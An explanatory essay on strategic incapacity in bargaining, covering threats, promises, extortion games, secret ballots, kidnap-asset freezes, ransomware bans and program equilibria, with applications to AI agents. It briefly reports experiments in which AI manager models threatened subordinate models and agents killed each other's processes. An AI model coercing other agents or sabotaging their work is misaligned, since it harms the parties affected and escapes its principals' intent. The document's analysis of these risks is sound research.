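# Strategic incapacity: when agents gain by being unable to receive threats or make promises

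## How threats and promises work

An agent has a strategic incapacity when it benefits from others knowing that it lacks some ability. The idea is part of bargaining theory and is easiest to see in extortion. Suppose that Alice and Bob run competing businesses and that each lets a software agent make some decisions. Alice's agent tells Bob's agent that Alice will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar example and points out that it can go badly in two ways. Bob may give up the market, or he may refuse, and Alice may then spend her $100 for no gain while his business suffers.

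Alice's message works only if Bob's agent can read and understand it, has the authority to pull out of the market, and can show that Bob has gone. If the agent visibly lacked any one of these, Alice might not bother to send the message. But such an agent might also be unable to sign a lease or agree to a truce, and the dispute over strategic incapacity is largely about whether the protection is worth losing those abilities.

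Software agents make this a practical question. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe an emerging economic layer in which AI agents transact too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee directly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, lists extortion among the dangers, including extortion of AI systems that act on someone's behalf. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes an experiment that put one model in charge of another, in which every manager model from a developer other than Anthropic escalated to threatening its subordinate. The result shows how readily models threaten, but not whether the threats work.

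### Commitment, threat and credibility

A commitment is a step that binds an agent to a later action, or to a rule for choosing it, even if the agent would then prefer otherwise. The standard illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), in which a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price now leaves him worse off than walking away, since he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. Once the seller has seen the contract, the seller must choose between accepting $16,000 and losing the sale.

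Schelling also noticed that the seller can try to undo the commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet. The commitment is therefore firmer when the third party is harder to reach.

A threat is a commitment to harm another agent unless that agent meets a demand, where carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. This last condition separates a threat from a warning. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, contrasts a landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser with one who says he will shoot. The first landowner would want to call the police anyway, so he is only passing on information. The second would rather not shoot when the moment comes, and the trespasser knows this.

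A threat needs a demand as well as a harm. *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (Machine, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with incompatible tasks on one computer system ended up killing each other's processes. Killing a rival's process is just conflict, but an agent would be making a threat if it committed beforehand to do so unless the rival stood down.

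A threat or promise is credible when the agent will in fact carry it out and the other side believes it for that reason. Once Bob has refused, the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and could no longer change his decision, so she would rather keep the money. Bob can work this out in advance and ignore her threat. Announcing her resolve does not help because, as Schelling put it in *The Art of Commitment*, "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true."

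Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, treated this built-in implausibility as the blackmailer's central problem and named four ways around it. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational blackmailer would do, or be or appear irrational. Binding and forfeits change what the blackmailer will do, while uncertainty and apparent irrationality work on the victim's beliefs, so a victim who sees through them again has reason to doubt the threat.

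### Moving first in the game of Chicken

An agent can gain from commitment even when nobody makes a demand. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. Each cell in the table below gives the first driver's payoff and then the second driver's.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
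| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The usual tool for such games is the Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines it as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each player does the best they can, given the strategies predicted for the others. If the players all expected a set of strategies that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by departing from it.

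Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one occurs. (In a third, each driver goes straight one time in ten.) A driver can determine this by committing to go straight. If the first driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the second driver sees this, the second driver must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so he swerves. Schelling used a legal phrase to describe this, saying that the committed driver has left the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident.

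The value of a visible first move depends on what happens when nobody has settled who yields. Myerson analyzes a game closely related to Chicken in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99 and a fight costs each of them 1. With no shared understanding of whose it is, each claims it with probability 0.99, and they fight about 98 times in 100, which reduces the expected payoff to each to zero. A visible first move avoids this, but if both sides rush to make one, in what is called a commitment race, they can both commit to not yielding and crash.

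### A numerical extortion game

Committing to go straight in Chicken is an unconditional commitment, but extortion needs a conditional one. If Alice bound herself to run the advertisements whatever Bob did, he would have no reason to leave. She has to bind herself to run them if he stays and not if he leaves. Schelling distinguishes a threat, which fixes a course of reaction, from an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action.

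In a simple game, an extortionist threatens a target and demands 40. If the extortionist carries out the threat, the extortionist loses 10 and the target loses 100.

| Outcome | Extortionist | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target complies | +40 | −40 |
| Target refuses, extortionist backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, extortionist carries out the threat | −10 | −100 |

If the target refuses, the extortionist loses nothing by backing down and 10 by carrying out the threat, so without a prior commitment he backs down. The target foresees this and refuses. Suppose the extortionist first posts a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. A forfeit of 5 changes nothing, because losing 5 is still better than losing 10. With any forfeit above 10, he loses less by carrying out the threat, so the target must choose between losing 40 by paying and losing 100 by refusing.

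Nash equilibrium alone does not distinguish these two situations. In one equilibrium, the target refuses and the extortionist would let the refusal pass. In another, the target complies and the extortionist would have punished a refusal. The második is also an equilibrium because the extortionist never has to carry out a threat that succeeds, so making it leaves the extortionist no worse off. The commitment gives the target a reason to believe in the punishment.

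Real targets do not always comply, even with a committed extortionist. They may misread the message, or they may be stubborn. Let p be the probability of compliance, as the extortionist estimates it before committing. He gains 40 with probability p and loses 10 with probability 1 − p, so a committed threat pays when

40p > 10(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 0.2. A target that complies half the time is worth threatening, with an average gain of 15. One that complies a tenth of the time is not, since the extortionist would lose 5 on average.

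Once a target has received a committed threat, it always loses less by complying. A target that complies only a tenth of the time would lose 94 on average from each threat it received. But an extortionist who knows how rarely the target complies sends no threat, so the target loses nothing. A target that handles threats badly can therefore do better than one that handles them well, provided that the extortionist knows this.

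The target's loss of 100 does not appear in the threshold. If the threatener demands D and would lose c by carrying out the threat, the threshold is c/(D + c). This helps with an old disagreement over whether a threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener. *The Strategy of Conflict* argues that it does not, since the threatener loses nothing by making a threat that is certain to succeed. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, however, lists as a relevant factor that the threat harms the target much more than the threatener. The formula is consistent with both. If the extortionist would lose 400 by carrying out the threat, four times the damage to the target, making the threat would still be worthwhile, but only against a target that complied more than about 91 times in 100. Schelling himself allowed that the threatener's own loss starts to matter once there is some chance that the target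 will not heed the threat. That chance is hard to rule out in practice, so the most worrying threats are those the threatener would lose little by carrying out.

### What a threat needs from its target

A target needs five abilities before p can be expected to rise above 0.2.

For a threat to work, the target has to receive it. A target that never hears the demand behaves as it would have anyway, and it would almost certainly not hand 40 to a stranger unprompted.

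The target of a threat has to understand the message, including the evidence behind it. Schelling observes that communicating a threat means communicating the commitment too, and words alone rarely do that. A robber can prove he has a loaded gun by showing it, but not just by saying so. A target that can read the demand but cannot assess the commitment has some reason to treat the threat as a bluff.

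The target of a threat has to be able to do what the extortionist demands. Schelling's robber gets nothing from a rich victim who is carrying no money, unless he can hold a hostage until he is paid. Bob's agent is in a similar position if it has no authority to close the business and no way to reach Bob.

For a threat to work, the target has to be able to show that it complied. Suppose an extortionist demands 40 and threatens a punishment that would make the target lose 100, but cannot tell compliance from refusal and so punishes with probability r either way. The target then expects to lose 100r if it refuses and 40 + 100r if it complies. Complying does not make punishment less likely, so a target that understands this will refuse.

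For a threat to work, the target must also mind the penalty more than the demand. In the numerical game, the target loses 100 if it is punished and 40 if it complies. If insurance covered 70 of the 100, the target would lose only 30 from the penalty and would do better to refuse. Schelling lists sharing the risk with others in this way among a target's defenses.

Removing any one of these can protect the target, and most of Schelling's examples, from the secret ballot to the negotiator with a restricted agenda, work this way. But the extortionist has to learn that it is missing before he commits. If he finds out afterwards, he is already bound, and the outcome is the worst line of the table, −10 and −100.

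### What a promise needs

A promise is a commitment to another agent, who can hold the promiser to it. The buyer's bet on the house was not a promise to the seller, who would gladly have released him from it. *An Essay on Bargaining* explains the difference using a legal privilege of corporations, the "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but one that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its partners couldn't enforce its promises.

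To make a promise, an agent must be able to communicate it, bind itself to the other party and carry it out. Someone must also be able to check whether the agent kept the promise. According to Schelling, enforcement requires only an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due.

Without enforcement, promises have the same credibility problem as threats. Myerson shows this with two rounds of a game in which each player can be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 30; if both are aggressive, each gets 20; and if only one is aggressive, he gets 50 and the other gets nothing. One player would like to promise to be friendly in the second round if the other is friendly in the first. If the other player believed this, he would be friendly in the first round, because a friendly partner in the second round is worth an extra 30 to him and aggression in the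 first gains only 20. But in the second round the promiser does better by being aggressive, whatever he said. The other player knows this, so both are aggressive in both rounds.

Promises and threats also depend on each other. Extortion usually includes a promise that payment will end the matter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better when the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. In the numerical game, a target that expected three successive demands of 40 would lose 120 by paying each time and 100 by refusing at the start, so it would refuse.

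The target may also need to make a promise. If Alice wants Bob to stay out of the market for a year, a single payment is not enough, and Bob's agent must be able to commit him to staying out. Schelling remarks that the power to bind oneself is a disadvantage to the victim in such cases. Bob's agent uses the same power to sign a supply contract. Similarly, proof that Bob kept a promise reassures a customer and an extortionist equally well.

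### Four positions

Supporters of strategic incapacity argue that an agent does best if it visibly lacks, before any threat is made, one of the abilities that a threat depends on. Those who want the agent to keep the power to promise reply that the same lack can shut it out of agreements worth more than avoiding the threats. Others would let the agent hear every threat but follow a known policy of refusing, which brings p below 0.2 without closing any channel. Advocates of surrogate goals would give the agent an added goal whose failure doesn't harm its principal (the person or firm it acts for), so that threats are aimed at that goal instead of anything the principal values.

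## The case for being unable to receive, obey or prove

Schelling set out the case for strategic incapacity in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which later became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note from 1993, he recalled thinking of the central idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He argued that weakness often helps in bargaining. A government that cannot collect taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a government able to fund itself. Similarly, an extortionist threatens a target because he expects a useful response, so a target that visibly cannot give one is not worth threatening.

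### Being out of reach

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, takes an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, governing in the Duke's place, holds a prisoner he means to execute. He could also torture the man, but he has no reason to. Then the prisoner's sister arrives to plead for her brother's life. Angelo proposes a dishonorable bargain, she declines, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Torture has become useful to Angelo only because he now has someone he can gain by threatening. The sister would have done better if he had never learned who she was, or if she could have vanished into the crowd before he spoke.

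Kidnappers depend on the same kind of access, since they cannot collect a ransom if they cannot contact the victim's friends or relatives. Schelling therefore proposed a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, requiring the immediate confinement of everyone close to the victim. Ordinary institutions limit access in milder ways. Police forces that rotate their officers, or pair them at random, make it harder for criminals to bribe or threaten any particular one. A business that hires a collection agency can press its debtors for money without hearing their pleas or threats.

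An agent can also stay reachable on some subjects and not on others. Suppose two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's negotiators have no authority even to take notice of other goods, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion. Those negotiators can still reach a deal on cheese and automobiles, so their country gives up much less than it would by refusing to talk at all.

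Schelling adds that a target may destroy a channel openly. The threatener may know why the target did it, but he still cannot deliver the threat.

### Failing to understand

Even a message that arrives can fail if the target does not take it in. Schelling observes that threatening to give a crying child something to cry about does not work if the child is crying too loudly to hear, and that children sometimes appear to know this. He suggests that governments have used foreign-language troops against local uprisings partly because such troops are poor at picking up a crowd's threats and promises. He gives a similar account of the Detroit race riot of 1943, which state troops put down after the local police had failed. These examples are illustrations more than tests, since outside troops may also differ from local police in numbers, weapons and training.

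A driver at a busy intersection can gain by not looking at a policeman's signal. If he clearly sees the signal and ignores it, the policeman has to give him a ticket to protect his own authority. If the driver avoids looking and takes the right of way, the policeman may just think him stupid and let him go.

The driver is pretending, and a target of extortion could pretend too. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief might be even better because it is more convincing, but the target loses more if it fails to convince the extortionist. In the extortion game of the previous section, the extortionist demands 40, and the target loses 100 if he carries out his threat. If the extortionist commits to the threat anyway, a target who is only pretending not to understand can give in and lose 40, while one who truly doesn't understand will lose 100. However, because a pretender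 can give in, the extortionist has a reason to threaten him despite the pretense.

### Having nothing to hand over

During the Korean War, the US Treasury blocked Communist China's financial assets. Schelling relays unofficial reports that it also knowingly blocked some non-Communists' assets to protect the owners from threats to their relatives in China, since owners who could not transfer their money could not pay extortionists. He concluded that potential victims might sensibly have lobbied for heavier penalties on transferring their own funds, or even arranged for the authorities to mistake them temporarily for Communist sympathizers.

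Some everyday precautions remove the power to obey a particular demand. A time lock stops a bank manager from opening the vault for a robber. If a policeman writes the license number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before he speaks to the driver, the driver can no longer talk or frighten him out of issuing it. Some trucks carried a sign saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock system. The sign is as important as the lock, because a robber who doesn't know about the lock may still hold up the driver.

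A penalty for giving in is a weaker substitute because the target can still pay, though paying becomes less attractive. Schelling said that a sufficiently severe and certain penalty could protect a potential victim of blackmail. Suppose a target in the extortion game who pays a demand D must also pay a fine F. It will pay only if D + F is less than 100, so with a demand of 40, any fine above 60 makes it refuse. But the extortionist can ask for less. Under a fine of 80, he could demand 15, and the target would rather lose 95 than 100. The threat would then be worth making if he expected the target to comply more than 40 percent of the time. Only a fine of 100 or more would make the target refuse every demand.

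Schelling also noticed that a blackmailer who cannot lower his demand may offer to pay the victim's fine. If the demand were fixed at 90 and the fine were 30, the victim would refuse to pay a total of 120. If the blackmailer covered the fine, the victim would pay the 90 and the blackmailer would keep 60.

### Being unable to prove compliance

The secret ballot is Schelling's best example of useful incapacity, and probably the most widespread. A voter who can't prove how he voted has nothing to sell to a vote buyer. Threatening him is also useless, because any punishment would be unrelated to his actual vote.

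Secrecy protects the voter only because it is mandatory. If voters could choose to reveal their ballots, a gang could demand that they do so and treat anyone who declined as having disobeyed. The voter therefore has to lack any means of proof, including means that he would sometimes like to have. (Designers of cryptographic voting systems try to preserve this property.)

A threatener who can't see what each person did may tie his threat to something he can see. Schelling noted that someone bribing voters may have to pay them if his candidate wins, however each of them voted, and that an employer may punish all employees for one person's theft. A gang could threaten to punish a whole village if the gang's candidate lost there. Each voter would then have some reason to obey, but that reason is weak in a large electorate because a single vote rarely changes the result. The secret ballot would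 protect people much less in a village of ten voters.

### Being unable to make an enforceable promise

Some demands, such as Alice's demand that Bob stay out of the market for a year, require a promise from the target. Schelling wrote in a footnote to the essay that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect an agent from extortion, just as being unable to comply can. His example was again the ballot, where a voter's inability to bind himself to vote a certain way is a nuisance if he wants to sell his vote but makes him safer if he fears coercion.

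Schelling describes a case from a New York suburb in which the ability to promise could have become a liability. Some motorists carried cards identifying them to the police as members of a club. A member stopped by a policeman could show his card and pay a bribe. The card made his promise to keep quiet enforceable, so the policeman could rely on it. The card helped the motorist because he could decide when to show it. If the police had been able to recognize members on the road, they could have concentrated on stopping them and demanded payment from each, knowing that members could make this deal. A corporation's right to be sued similarly makes its ability to promise public, but it also lets the corporation borrow.

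### Timing and visibility

All of these incapacities help the target only if the threatener knows about them and the target had them before the threatener committed himself.

Schelling remarks that it does no good to be "incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a committed threat. A target that throws away its checkbook at this stage only increases its loss from 40 to 100.

Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to keep moving so that they do not become acquainted with any part of the crowd. They should catch nobody's eye, not blush at jeers, and act as if they could not tell one rioter from another, even one who has made himself conspicuous. The soldiers must appear deaf to threats as well as be deaf to them, because a rioter who thinks his threat is getting through may make it and then have to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off.

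In the extortion game, being unable to comply can hurt a target if the extortionist cannot see the incapacity. Suppose a share s of targets cannot comply, the others always comply, and the extortionist cannot tell them apart. He expects to gain from a threat whenever the chance of compliance is above 0.2, so he threatens everyone as long as s is below 0.8. Each target that cannot comply then loses 100, instead of the 40 it would have lost if it could pay.

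| Share unable to comply (s) | Extortionist's average gain per threat | Average loss per target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 85 |
| 0.9 | −5, so he makes no threats | 0 |

As more targets become unable to pay, the average loss across targets rises steadily until s reaches 0.8, when the threats stop and losses fall to zero. This makes it hard for the incapacity to spread one target at a time. A target that gave up the ability to pay while s was 0.3 would raise its own loss from 40 to 100 and protect nobody. If the extortionist could see which targets were unable to pay, that target would be safe immediately, however few others were also unable to pay.

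The figure of 0.8 also depends on the extortionist's demand, D, and his cost of carrying out the threat, c. Threats are profitable until s passes D/(D + c). Targets that can pay would rather hand over 90 than lose 100, so the extortionist could raise his demand to 90, which would raise the threshold to 0.9. If he kept the demand at 40 but carrying out the threat cost him only 1, the threshold would be about 0.98. Hidden incapacity therefore deters very little when carrying out the threat costs the extortionist little.

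### When a helpful adviser makes a defender worse off

If being able to receive information can be a disadvantage, a well-informed assistant may harm the person it is trying to help. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen even when an AI adviser makes no mistakes and wants exactly what the defender wants. They relate the result to Schelling's point that information can have negative value in strategic situations.

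In one of their examples, the world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

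Without an adviser, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and plays R, which gives the defender 3. Now suppose an AI knows the state and can tell the defender privately. A correct guess is better for the defender than declining, whichever move the attacker makes, so the AI will always reveal the state. The attacker knows the AI is there and plays L. The defender guesses correctly and gets 2.

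The defender would prefer the AI to stay silent, but silence helps only if the attacker expects it before moving. Once the attacker has chosen L, the AI can raise the defender's payoff from 1 to 2 by speaking. If the attacker had chosen R, speaking would raise it from 3 to 4. An AI that decides what to say after seeing the state therefore always has a reason to speak, and the attacker can predict this.

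The loss is larger in a second example, where the AI can only make public statements that the attacker can verify. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI can tell which.

| | Strong defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Attacker launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Attacker does nothing | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who cannot tell the two types apart expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If the AI is present and the defender is strong, the AI will prove it, because the attacker will then leave the defender alone. An attacker who hears nothing therefore concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5.

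Secret ballots have to be mandatory for the same reason. When people can prove what they know, those with good news will do so, and others can infer from everyone else's silence that they have none. Mattsson and colleagues point out that in both examples, an AI that committed to an uninformative policy would restore the outcome that would have occurred without the AI. The AI must commit before it learns the state, much as Schelling's target must become unreachable before the extortionist commits.

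The payoffs in these examples were chosen to prove that a good adviser can do harm, so they do not show how often one does. Neither example contains a threat in the strict sense, since the attacker does what is best for him given what he expects. Private information can also help. In another of their games, one of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, two players each choose one of two places to search for treasure and split it if they choose the same place. A defender who alone knows where the treasure is gets 3/4 on average instead of 1/2. Schelling likewise held that being known to be ignorant can help only when the two sides' interests partly overlap.

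### Italy's freeze on kidnap victims' assets

Kidnapping for ransom offers a large real-world test of inability to pay. A law of March 1991 required Italian authorities to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close families. Before then, individual magistrates could choose whether to do so.

Kidnapping did become rare in Italy, but the decline started well before the 1991 law, so the law alone does not explain it. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count 688 kidnappings for ransom between 1968 and 2012. There were 511 from 1974 to 1984, or about 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, or about ten a year. The practice largely faded away afterwards. Much of the decline came from Calabrian gangs operating in other regions, most of them probably part of the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia organization. These gangs carried out about half of the kidnappings that the study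 could classify, and their activity rose and fell sharply, while the numbers for other groups were fairly steady.

Several other things changed in the same years. The international drugs trade offered gangs more money at less risk. Police improved their techniques, and a new prison rule took privileges away from convicted kidnappers who did not cooperate. At Luino, armed officers killed four men before the men could carry out an abduction. Barbieri and Mete regard the asset freeze by itself as a weak explanation and put particular weight on politics. Television coverage had turned kidnapping into a public embarrassment, and the governing parties feared losing votes over it.

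The freeze also made families only partly unable to pay. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991, some of them from covert state funds. A kidnapper who expected the family's friends or the state to find the money had little reason to treat the family as unable to pay.

Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied how the law affected the kidnappings that still took place. They collected 134 cases from Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the hostage survived. In their model, the kidnapper decides each day whether to take the current offer, hold out for more, or let the hostage go. Offers rise as the family raises money, but each extra day brings a risk of capture, escape or death. A freeze should make kidnappers settle sooner because it slows the growth of the offers.

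A first statistical analysis found no significant effect of the law on the length of captivity. But kidnappings had been growing longer for decades, and once the researchers allowed for this trend, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day as one before it. The kidnappings after 1991 fell into two groups, with some ending within a few days and others lasting about 200 days on average.

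Schelling's timing condition may explain the split. The freeze begins only when the authorities learn about the kidnapping, so a kidnapper who drives his victim to a cash machine can empty the account before then. If the authorities do act in time, the family can often still raise the money from friends and business contacts, though this takes longer, so the law delays payment without making it impossible.

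The Sardinian evidence is thin, though. Only 13 percent of the cases came after the law, and the freeze applied throughout Italy, leaving no region for comparison. In one test, the increase in very short kidnappings was statistically significant, but its estimated size was below 10⁻⁴⁷, which doesn't help in judging whether the law mattered in practice. Detotto and colleagues also caution that they could not model the decision to kidnap and that they relied on cases reported to the police. A freeze gives families a new reason not to report, so the shortest kidnappings may be missing from the data.

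Inability to pay can come too late to prevent a kidnapping, as it did for Cesare Casella. The 'Ndrangheta seized him in Pavia in January 1988, and in August his family paid a billion lire, which the kidnappers called a first instalment. A magistrate who had taken over the case then froze the relatives' bank accounts, a step that was still discretionary. The gang later raised its demands to five billion lire. Casella freed himself in January 1990, after 743 days. A single case cannot show whether the freeze lengthened his captivity, but the gang already had a hostage and had little to gain by letting him go for nothing.

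Researchers disagree about the freeze's overall effect. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, in *Ransom Kidnapping*, an encyclopedia entry, conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may also affect the number of hostage deaths and the length of captivity. Deaths are hard to attribute to the freeze because sentencing changed too. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that a larger share of kidnappings ended in death after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which reduced the additional punishment for murder. The trend reversed when Italy later raised the penalty for killing a hostage. On this evidence, the freeze may have helped keep kidnapping rare after 1991, but it cannot have started the decline.

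### Banning ransomware payments

The British government wants to apply the same reasoning to ransomware. A Cabinet Office press release of December 3, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026), announced a plan to ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations. The government expects criminals to lose interest in attacks that cannot earn them anything. The ban is not yet law, but ministers intend to include it in the National Security Bill.

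Attackers can easily recognize a hospital or a council, but they may not be able to recognize every infrastructure operator that the ban covers. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government will inform those companies privately and, for security reasons, will not publish a definitive list. The government did not answer a question about how the ban could deter a gang that does not know whether it covers a given victim. A covered company that is not publicly named would be like the hidden targets in the table above, unable to pay but still worth threatening. A gang that has already locked a victim's files loses almost nothing by leaving them locked, so hidden inability to pay would have to be very common before it deterred such a gang.

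Experts have questioned whether even a visible ban would have much influence on which organizations criminals attack, because ransomware attacks are largely opportunistic. A gang that sends malicious software to thousands of organizations may learn only afterwards which ones it has hit.

A ban also only penalizes paying and doesn't make it impossible. A hospital that has lost access to its patient records may face harm far greater than any fine, and might look for a way to pay through someone else. The British government had earlier planned to require victims outside the banned sectors to notify officials before paying, so that officials could block some payments. Martin notes that neither the announcement nor the accompanying statement to Parliament mentioned this requirement. Under the new plan, medium and large organizations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering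 it, but would disclose a payment only after making it.

The broader argument for bans is that each payment encourages attacks on other people. Detotto and colleagues cite Brandt and Sandler's estimate, from data on hostage-taking by terrorists, that each concession leads to two or three further abductions. They also cite Block and Tinsley's objection that a ban punishes the victim instead of the criminal. Both points can be true, because a victim who obeys the ban may bear a heavy loss while most of the benefit goes to people whom criminals then leave alone.

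It will be difficult to tell whether the British ban works. The government still lacks complete data on ransomware attacks and plans to introduce compulsory reporting alongside the ban, so recorded attacks could rise even if actual attacks fell. It is also spending £90 million on cyber security support for small and medium-sized businesses, which could reduce successful attacks whether or not the ban deters anyone. Comparing public bodies with similar private organizations that are still allowed to pay would be more informative than the national total, provided researchers also checked whether gangs had moved from one group to the other.

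## The case for keeping the power to promise

Although being unable to bind himself largely protects a voter from vote buyers, a company that could not bind itself would struggle to find trading partners. Schelling accepted this in the essay that sets out the case for incapacity, treating a corporation's "right" to be sued as a condition of doing business. Those who want agents to keep the power to promise think the deals it makes possible usually outweigh the threats it exposes them to. Many also want agents to get better at binding themselves and at reading one another's commitments.

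### Bargains that fail without a promise

Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both men know he will have no reason to keep his word once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess a secret that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has none, do something shameful in front of his captor. The prisoner wins his release by giving the kidnapper a threat to use against him, which is the opposite of what an agent seeking incapacity would do.

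Ordinary bargains can also fail when one side cannot make a credible promise. A client may refuse to hire a contractor who has no assets to pay damages, and an employer may offer less to a union that cannot promise not to strike.

People have substitutes for enforceable promises, but these can be wasteful or slow. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy whatever makes it useful. Parties can also split a deal into small steps. If two donors each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does too, neither wants to pay first. If they take turns making payments of $10,000, neither ever has more than $10,000 at risk. Small steps do not help the prisoner, because the kidnapper cannot release him in stages.

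Software agents may find it especially hard to earn trust. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the lasting reputation that makes a person's promises credible. But an agent made of code can let others read that code.

### Two programs that read each other

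The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 and costs the other player 2, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, notes that one conditional commitment would solve the problem. If Player 1 were bound to cooperate if and only if Player 2 did, Player 2 would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so would cooperate. This commitment is difficult because Player 1 cannot see what Player 2 is choosing.

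In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gets around this by having each player submit a program instead of a move. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

Suppose both players submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

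The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Player 1 submits a different program, the texts don't match and Player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 0 if his new program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both are less than 2, so he has no reason to switch, and the same is true of Player 2. The result does not depend on goodwill or on the players meeting again.

It depends on the computer actually running the programs the players submitted. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* notes that some blockchains already host commitment devices of this general type. The program is older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work published in 1984.

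### Cooperation without identical code

Matching text is a brittle test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the copy does. Agents written separately by two companies would almost never pass.

One alternative is to cooperate only after proving that the other agent will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents programs that can cooperate with differently written counterparts but never cooperate with one that defects. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a program of this type that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

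Two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for proof about the other. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that the two copies cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from the code, so by a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, it can prove that the copies cooperate.

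Another alternative is for programs to simulate each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, build on a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but every step has a chance ε of ending the chain with cooperation, which then passes back to the start. If ε is 0.05, the chain averages about 20 steps. A program that always defects gets 3 when the other program cooperates without simulating and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

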